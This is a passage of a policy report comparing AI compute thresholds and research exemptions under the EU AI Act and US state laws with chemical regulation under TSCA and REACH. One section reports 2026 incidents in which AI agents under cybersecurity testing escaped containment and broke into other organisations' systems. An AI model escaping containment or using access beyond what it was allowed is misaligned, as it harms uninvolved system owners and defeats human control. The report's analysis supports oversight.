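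The rule of six leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the texts. This makes little difference for Llama, since only about 5 percent of its training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues report a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rule of six gives a result about 6 percent lower.

The error can be much larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, as the method requires, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

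The two methods generally agree to within a factor of two. That difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds, but it can determine whether a model close to either threshold counts as above it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simpler and reveals less about a model's design, but would have developers report both estimates so that regulators can question large mismatches.

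Developers and regulators also need to agree on which operations count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, notes that there is no agreed standard. It adds that most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The AI Act also counts later training and the generation of artificial training data.

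### Why legislators chose compute

Erben and colleagues give four reasons for using training compute: it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before release, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with cost. Only the first reason concerns how well compute indicates what a model can do. They call compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment, but acknowledge that better algorithms and new training methods have weakened the correlation.

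A developer can use the rule of six to estimate its training compute as soon as it has settled on a model size and a dataset. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the main training run whether it will exceed a threshold. A regulator told at that point has some warning but no trained model to test yet.

Outside checking is harder than the third reason implies. A cloud company can confirm a customer's compute figure from its records, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand them, and if a developer uses its own data centre, no cloud company has such records. Undeclared training runs are even harder to discover. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report.

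The fourth reason is cost, because a compute threshold is meant to spare universities and small companies. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. If each hour costs $2, that run costs roughly $140 million and a run of 10²⁵ operations costs $14 million, so few organisations would reach either level unintentionally.

Erben and colleagues add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. But a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could stay below the threshold without weakening its model, and developers already have a commercial reason to look for more efficient methods.

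The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ operations

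The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, and compute helps to define both. The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That left developers of smaller models unsure whether they were covered, so the Commission added a compute threshold in its July 2025 guidelines. A model generally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

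A model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Most capable language models on the market exceed 10²³ operations, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. Exceeding that figure suggests that a model is general-purpose, but the model must still meet the legal definition. A large model that can only transcribe speech, for instance, is not general-purpose.

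In this first tier, the company that puts the model on the market (the provider) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

#### What the Act presumes

The second tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the wording as of July 2026, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its provider used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

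Exceeding 10²⁵ operations therefore shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the developer. The compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is enough to put it in the second tier until Meta shows that it is not among the most capable models. A model below the threshold can also enter the tier if tests show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it on other grounds, such as its number of users.

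Under the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

#### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The second trigger matters most in practice, because a company that has reserved the chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations already knows that its model will meet the condition. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the company commits the compute, which is typically three to four weeks before training begins. They also recommend a fuller notice after training and another once the model is final.

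The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must base this argument on what the model can do. For example, it might show that it trained the model inefficiently and that the model scores far below the leading ones on standard tests. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the second tier.

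An AI developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold takes on extra duties, but it can escape them by showing that the model has limited capability. The low-volume exemption in TSCA also lets evidence about the particular case override a number, but there the evidence counts against the company. The exemption gives companies a shorter review for chemicals made in small volumes, and the EPA can refuse it because of the substance's hazard.

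#### Duties in the second tier

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack. The Act does not set a pass mark for the evaluation. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, and one that follows neither a code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* sets out.

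Both tiers of duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the one the EU later adopted. Companies that trained or planned to train a larger model had to tell the federal government their plans, how they protected the model against theft, and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

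California's SB 53 still uses this number as a compute threshold. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. He had vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that also relied on a compute threshold.

#### SB 53 and its revenue test

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started training one and intend to use that many. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade human control.

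Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

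Under a second test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about the results, and how they guard their models against theft. In their release reports, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

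Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

Suppose a start-up with $2 billion from investors but almost no customers trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and an established company with $5 billion in revenue trains an equally capable one. Only the established company has to publish a safety framework and its risk assessments, even though the models are equally hazardous. The revenue test measures a company's ability to handle the paperwork. It may also indicate reach, since a company with high revenue often has many customers, but the test also counts affiliates' revenue, which may come from an unrelated business.

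The California legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". They acknowledged that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law. But the start-up in the example is not behind the frontier, so this reason does not justify the lighter burden it gets under the revenue test.

#### New York's RAISE Act

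New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a different second test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, that version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the two tests would select nearly the same models, but the cost test would exempt more of them as chips became cheaper.

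Governor Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025. Lawmakers agreed to replace the cost test with a $500 million revenue test and to lower the penalties, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including its two tiers and its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. The state can also impose larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

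New York also requires large frontier developers to register. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years, and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

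Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026. Its law is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### South Korea and the rules side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the safety duties, along with other criteria. A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

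| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ operations, as a guide, and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
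| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | As above | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
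| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Release reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and registration of large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
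| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, plus further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year |

Llama 3.1 405B falls under both sets of European duties but none of the other duties in the table. The penalties vary even more than the thresholds. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the highest European fine is $300 million, while California can ask for $1 million per violation.

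### Assessment and disclosure without prior approval

All the rules in the table allow a developer to train and release a model without waiting for a regulator's approval. TSCA, by contrast, requires even a small producer to wait for the EPA's decision. New York's registration is closer to REACH, which requires a file but no finding of safety.

Disclosure can still constrain a developer, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to withhold any model that can help design a pathogen breaks the law if it then releases one. But the company writes its own framework and can make its promises vague, which makes them easier to keep. The AI Act goes further by letting the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, though the Commission would normally do so after the model is on the market.

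The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Light duties also suit a threshold based on training compute, which is a crude proxy for risk, as Heim and Koessler argued. But such duties may not be enough for a dangerous model, because a published assessment does not prevent harm unless somebody acts on it.

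Some proposals in Congress would add stronger powers. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

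A Senate draft comes closest to the EPA's powers over new chemicals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026, so the only compute thresholds in force in the United States were in state law.

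## Exemptions for research in chemical and AI law

Chemists can't test a new substance until they make it, and developers can't find out what a new model can do until they train it. Heavy duties at that stage could prevent the tests that regulators rely on. TSCA, REACH and the AI Act all exempt some research. California's SB 53, by contrast, imposes duties even for models that a developer uses only internally.

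### Research chemicals under TSCA

Section 5(h)(3) of TSCA lets a company make a new chemical for research without sending the EPA a premanufacture notice if it makes only "small quantities". The EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains that the company does not have to apply for the exemption. The company may do the research to develop a product, and it may sell the substance to others for their own research. If the EPA questions the exemption, the company has to prove that it qualifies.

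The low-volume exemption ends at 10,000 kg a year, but the research exemption has no fixed limit. The eCFR defines small quantities as those "not greater than reasonably necessary" for the research, so an engineer who needs two tonnes of a chemical to try out a reactor may in principle make that much. When the EPA first compiled the TSCA Inventory, it presumed that anything under 1,000 pounds (454 kg) a year was for research. It later decided against a numerical limit, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that no single figure would suit the variety of research in the chemical industry. Everyone who commented on the point agreed.

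The other conditions, in the EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024), mostly concern how people handle the substance. A "technically qualified individual", meaning someone with the training or experience to understand the risks, must use it or directly supervise its use. The company must review the health information it already has, such as test results, a supplier's warning or a worker's bad reaction. It must warn everyone who works with the substance of any risk it finds, for example with labels or written notices. It does not have to test for unknown risks.

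A laboratory may skip this review if it follows prudent practices for chemicals of unknown toxicity and sends the substance only to other laboratories that do the same. Staff who treat every new substance as if it were toxic need to know less about each one. The regulation describes a laboratory as a contained facility that uses relatively small quantities, in containers that one person can easily handle.

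Companies that use the exemption must also keep records. Because they do not apply for it beforehand, these records are probably the EPA's best evidence if it later checks a claim.

The exemption ends when the substance goes to consumers or into ordinary commercial use. The company may dispose of leftover material, burn it as fuel or turn it into other chemicals. It may also sell a finished article that contains the substance. In the EPA's example, a company may sell a car painted with an experimental pigment, but not a can of the paint. To sell the leftover material itself, it must file a premanufacture notice or use another exemption. Several companies asked for a quicker review of such one-off sales. The EPA refused because it could not find in advance that all such sales "will not present an unreasonable risk".

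A company that wants to test whether customers will buy a new chemical needs a separate test-marketing exemption, which allows limited sales over a set period. The company must apply for it and show that the trial will not present an unreasonable risk.

### Research chemicals under REACH

REACH does not require registration below one tonne a year, so most laboratory work is exempt. According to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), scientific research below one tonne is also exempt from REACH's restrictions and from authorisation, the permission that companies need to use certain very hazardous substances. The research must take place under "controlled conditions". Under ECHA guidance quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), this means that the laboratory must have measures to minimise or control exposure, such as limiting access to qualified people.

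Research on products and production processes often needs more than a tonne of a substance, for example to run a pilot plant for a year or try a new process in a full-scale factory. Article 9 of REACH, *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), exempts a company from registering the substance for five years, in whatever quantity the research requires. The company may work alone or with customers it lists in a notification to ECHA. Britain kept an equivalent scheme after leaving the EU. HSE's *UK REACH exemption for the purposes of Product and Process Orientated Research* lists the notification's contents as the substance's identity and hazard classification, the research programme and the expected quantity.

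ECHA can ask for more information and impose conditions, for instance that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance and that none of it reaches the public. If five years are not enough, the company can request up to five more, or up to ten for medicines and for substances that it does not put on the market. It has to justify the request with a research programme, as ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022) describes.

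### Why research chemicals seem safe to exempt

A research chemical may be as toxic as any on the market and is often untested, so the case for exempting it depends on low exposure. Exposure should stay low if the quantity is small, the few people who handle the substance are trained, and it stays in the laboratory. When the quantity is large, REACH compensates by requiring a notification and a list of customers and by setting a time limit.

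In the 1980s this reasoning became harder to apply, because companies wanted to test genetically engineered microorganisms outdoors. A microorganism can multiply after release, so a small starting quantity does not guarantee low exposure. In 1986 the EPA acknowledged that it might have to change its definition of "small quantities" for these tests. According to J. J. Keller's *Activities conducted outside a structure*, companies may now test certain listed microorganisms outdoors without prior review if they first send the EPA a signed certification that includes the location.

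### Research and internal use in AI law

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the AI Act's research exclusions as they stood in July 2026. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before the developer markets it or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

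Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. Trying out a recruitment tool on real applicants would fit this definition, but a model unexpectedly getting out of a simulation fits it poorly because nobody intended a real-world test.

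The Act does not explicitly say whether it covers a model that a developer uses in its own business and never sells. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it usually does. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". Under the preamble, a general-purpose model counts as marketed once its developer builds it into such a system. One objection is that the Act's scope clause mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Pistillo replies that the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones.

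Pistillo also uses REACH to interpret "scientific research" in the AI Act. In REACH, scientific research differs from product research in scale and purpose. By analogy, a team that trains a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw is doing scientific research, while a team that improves the training of the company's next product is not. Pistillo acknowledges that both criteria have problems, because particle physicists at CERN do pure science on an enormous scale, and a method that researchers discover out of curiosity may end up in a product. If scale counts, though, a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations would be hard to describe as laboratory work, and compute would limit the AI exemption much as the one-tonne threshold limits the chemical exemption.

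SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use, so a developer can have duties even for a model it never releases to customers. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must also regularly send the state summaries of these risks.

### Full compute before the first customer

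Suppose a chemist makes 50 grams of the printing-ink additive from the earlier example. The chemist's company then makes 200 kg in a pilot plant, and finally 5 tonnes a year for sale. The first batch is a hundred-thousandth of the final yearly volume. Exposure will probably grow with production, so a research exemption mostly covers cases that a volume threshold would have exempted anyway.

An AI developer does most of a model's training before release. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B before releasing it. A law that exempts everything before release therefore exempts models that are already far above its compute threshold. Few people use a model at that stage, just as few people are exposed to a research chemical, but the model has its capability as soon as training ends.

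A model under test can be more hazardous than the version on sale, because developers often switch off safeguards to measure the most that a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

AI researchers, like chemists, are few and trained, but this does less to protect other people in AI research than in chemistry. In a chemistry laboratory, the person handling a substance is usually the one it would harm, so a warning reaches the person at risk. If a model being tested attacks a computer on the internet, the victim is the computer's owner, who has no part in the research and receives no warning, so the safety of the test depends almost entirely on containment.

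### Escapes from test environments in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. The models, which were working as autonomous agents, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models that escaped was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

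The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Unlike OpenAI's models, which had broken through a barrier, Anthropic's used an internet connection left open because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest incident took place in April, so it went undiscovered for about three months. Soares' *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reported that in September Google disclosed a similar case involving three companies.

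Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several such incidents. The harm from each one is also harder to limit than the harm from a chemical spill. An agent with internet access is more like the EPA's microorganisms than a solvent in this respect, because it can keep reaching further systems for as long as it runs, whereas a dropped flask releases at most its contents.

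### The dispute over the EU exclusion

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

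*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

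Some lawyers argue that the research exclusion puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. Article 2(8) mentions testing, and both companies were testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment something enters the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

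In its July 2025 guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission maintains that a developer must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting with the large pre-training run. Other parts of the Act support this reading. For example, the duty to notify the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ operations normally arises before release, and would make little sense if the law ignored everything that happens before a model reaches the market. The Commission has already acted on its reading once. According to Soares, it confirmed that OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required after models escaped from a test in May.

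Whether the Article 2(8) exemption applies may depend on which model was involved. The exemption no longer covers a model that was already on the EU market when the test took place. If the developer was preparing the model for sale, the Commission can argue that the developer's duties had begun with training. The Commission's case is weakest for a prototype the developer never meant to sell, although such a prototype can be the developer's most capable model. OpenAI described its prototype as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it named.

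The remedies also suit products better than prototypes. Withdrawing a model from the EU market has no effect if the model was never on that market, and OpenAI has already deactivated its prototype. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should focus on preventing further incidents, possibly by restricting internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

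### The case for keeping an exemption

Developers need to run dangerous tests to make models safer. Anthropic says it uses its cybersecurity tests to find out what a model can do and then design suitable safeguards. If a developer had to complete a full risk assessment before running any test, it would lack the evidence for the assessment. Chemical companies would have the same problem if they needed toxicity data before making the first gram of a chemical.

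Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and the organisations it contacted had not known about them. A company that expects a fine for every escape has less reason to search and publish. A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem only if regulators could detect unreported incidents.

Universities and small companies also have a good claim to an exemption, but it would matter little to them because their models rarely come near the compute thresholds. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants clearer rules and fines that deter violations rather than a ban on research.

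REACH's rule for product research offers a possible compromise for AI law. Small-scale research would stay exempt, but a developer whose research model exceeds a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, name its testing partners and accept conditions on containment. Notification alone would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because neither the company nor its partner knew that the test environment was connected to the internet. Requiring someone to check every connection before the tests began might have prevented them.

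## The cost argument for exempting small quantities

A chemical on sale reaches customers, so the reasons for exempting research no longer apply to it. The case for exempting small commercial quantities is mostly economic. Safety tests cost about the same whether a company makes one tonne a year or a thousand, but the results are worth more at a thousand tonnes because they can protect more people. Below some volume, the tests cost more than they are worth.

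### The break-even volume

A regulator who accepts this argument should require tests when:

probability of hazard × harm per kilogram taken in × share of production taken in × volume > cost of testing

The probability is the chance, judged before any testing, that the substance has the hazard in question. The harm is in money, so that it can be compared with the cost. The share is the intake-to-production ratio, the part of a chemical's production that ends up in people's bodies, in parts per million. Because volume is a yearly figure, the cost has to be yearly too, which means spreading the price of the tests over the years the substance is on sale. Solving for volume gives:

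break-even volume = yearly cost of testing ÷ (probability × harm per kilogram × share)

Suppose, for illustration, that testing a substance costs €30,000 and the company will sell it for ten years, so the tests cost €3,000 a year. Suppose also that the substance has a 1 in 20 chance of being hazardous, that people take in 10 grams of every tonne, and that each gram they take in does €1,000 of harm if the substance is hazardous. A tonne would then do €10,000 of harm if hazardous, so the expected harm is €500 a tonne. The tests are worth their cost if the company sells more than 6 tonnes a year.

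| Change to the example | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None | 6 tonnes a year |
| People take in 1 part per million | 60 tonnes |
| People take in 1,000 parts per million | 60 kg |
| The substance is certainly hazardous | 300 kg |
| The company sells it for only three years | 20 tonnes |

A law with one cut-off for every substance ignores differences in these other factors. One of them, the share taken in, differs more than a thousandfold among the chemicals that researchers have measured.

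The formula also assumes that the tests always detect the hazard and that somebody then prevents all the harm. If the results prevent only half of it, the break-even volume doubles to 12 tonnes. The formula leaves out damage to wildlife and what toxicologists learn from a test about similar molecules. Including either would lower the break-even volume.

### What REACH's tests cost

ECHA's *Practical considerations before testing* lists indicative laboratory prices from a 2012 industry catalogue. The health and environmental tests for the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, cost about €31,000 in total. The main tests that REACH adds at 10 tonnes cost roughly another €220,000, two-thirds of it for the 28-day study and the screening for effects on reproduction.

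Few companies pay the full list price, because they often have some data already or can use results from a related substance. *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy* (Ostertag, Marscheider-Weidemann and colleagues, 2004) allowed for this when forecasting the average cost of registration, including paperwork and fees. It also reported higher estimates from the German chemical industry association. The table compares both with a year's sales at an assumed price of €10 per kilogram.

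| Yearly volume | Average forecast | Industry estimate | A year's sales at €10 per kg | Average forecast as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | €13,100 | €20,000 | €10,000 | 131% |
| 10 tonnes | €83,750 | €240,000 | €100,000 | 84% |
| 100 tonnes | €201,130 | €400,000 | €1 million | 20% |
| 1,000 tonnes | €252,450 | €400,000 to €1 million | €10 million | 2.5% |

At €100 per kilogram, a plausible price for a specialised product, the shares would be a tenth as large. These are forecasts from before REACH took effect, and actual costs vary widely. *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier*, by the European chemical industry association Cefic, gives a range of €50,000 to €2 million.

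The figures support the premise that testing costs grow much more slowly than volume, since the average forecast rises only about 19-fold between 1 and 1,000 tonnes. But they don't support REACH's thresholds. At exactly one tonne, the first set of tests has to prevent €13.10 of harm per kilogram of a year's output to be worth its cost. Registration costs about €51,000 more at 1,000 tonnes than at 100, which is only 5 cents per kilogram, or 60 cents on the industry's highest estimate. The tests that REACH adds at 1,000 tonnes look for serious effects, namely cancer and harm to the next generation, so by the formula many of them should start at a much lower volume.

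The rise at 10 tonnes is also hard to justify. When a company goes from just under 10 tonnes to 10, its expected bill grows by about €70,000, although the extra kilograms add almost nothing to the risk. Ostertag and colleagues criticised this jump as unrelated to risk. The jump also gives companies a reason to limit production. One small company interviewed for the European Parliament briefing *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs* said it watched its output closely to stay in its band, and that new orders could be a problem.

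### Products and companies that cannot pay

Another argument for low-volume exemptions is that small producers can't afford the tests. People often combine it with the argument that smaller quantities mean less exposure. In *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023), several of whom work for chemical companies, call tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect" stand-in for exposure, and add that low-tonnage products probably can't bear the cost of extensive testing.

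The break-even formula can conflict with exemptions based on ability to pay. A multinational may make 2 tonnes a year of a catalyst and could easily pay to test it, while a family firm that makes 2,000 tonnes a year of a cheap solvent might struggle to pay. The formula favours exempting the catalyst and testing the solvent.

Small firms are at a disadvantage because, as the European Parliament's briefing explains, they tend to spread their costs over many substances, each with a small volume. The briefing cites estimates that testing costs, spread over ten years, are €404 per tonne for a substance made at 3 tonnes a year and €7 per tonne for one made at 3,000 tonnes. But it also puts the total cost of REACH at around 0.1 percent of a firm's yearly turnover, and at most about 1 percent. That estimate is from 2013, before most low-volume substances were due for registration.

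If a test is worth more to the public than it costs, a company's inability to pay is a reason to help it pay. REACH already charges small firms lower fees and lets companies share the cost of data. A product whose profits would never cover the tests is a harder case, because its maker will withdraw it. Nobody then pays for testing, and society loses whatever the product was worth to its maker and customers. The loss may be small if a good substitute exists, or large if the only substitute is more toxic.

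When the EPA barred PFAS and some other persistent chemicals from the low-volume exemption, the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, objected. According to the office's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the New Chemicals Regulations Under the TSCA*, the EPA had not adequately assessed the effect on small businesses. That could well be true even if the risks justify the exclusion.

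### The chip industry's case

The strongest industrial example in the 2026 debate over TSCA came from the semiconductor industry. At a hearing on 4 March (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026), Senator Kevin Cramer said the industry reports needing up to 15 years of testing and millions of dollars to bring one new chipmaking chemical to the US market. By the time a company recovers that money, he said, chipmakers have moved on to newer chemicals. He described chipmaking chemicals as extremely low-volume substances used in tightly controlled clean rooms, and said that Europe and Asia approve them in under three months.

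David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the senators that chip factories use the chemicals in closed, automated systems, which keeps the risk to workers and the environment minimal. He asked for a narrow pathway for low-volume chemicals used this way, and said the industry was not seeking "open-ended exemptions".

Isaacs's case depends more on the share of the chemical that people take in than on the volume. If practically none of a chemical escapes from the machines, the break-even volume is very high and even large quantities may not justify much testing. If some of it leaves in wastewater, a regulator can learn little from the quality of the clean room. His evidence therefore supports an exemption based on kilograms less well than one based on measured or well-estimated releases, like the EPA's low release and exposure exemption. Cramer's point about short product lives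 does fit the formula, because a chemical that sells for three years has less time to earn back the cost of its tests and also less time to do harm.

Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, opposed letting new chemicals skip review. She told the committee that 80 percent of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 had entered commerce without a formal safety review, sometimes because the EPA was reasonably confident about them and sometimes because its 90 days had run out. She linked the policies of those decades to contaminated sites and drinking water that were very expensive to clean up. One idea in the Senate draft was to approve a chemical only for the uses in its application and bind every company in the supply chain to a safety plan. Freedhoff called it creative but thought it would be hard to run and would take staff away from reviews.

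Richard Engler, speaking for a coalition of chemical companies, said missing data was not the main cause of the EPA's delays. If he is right, a waiver from testing would save chipmakers less time than Cramer's figures suggest.

### Hazards that low volumes leave untested

Rudén and Hansson (2009) argue against the exemption in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, and regard the one-tonne threshold as a political compromise. REACH doesn't require enough data to classify a substance for harm from repeated doses below 10 tonnes, or as a carcinogen below 1,000 tonnes.

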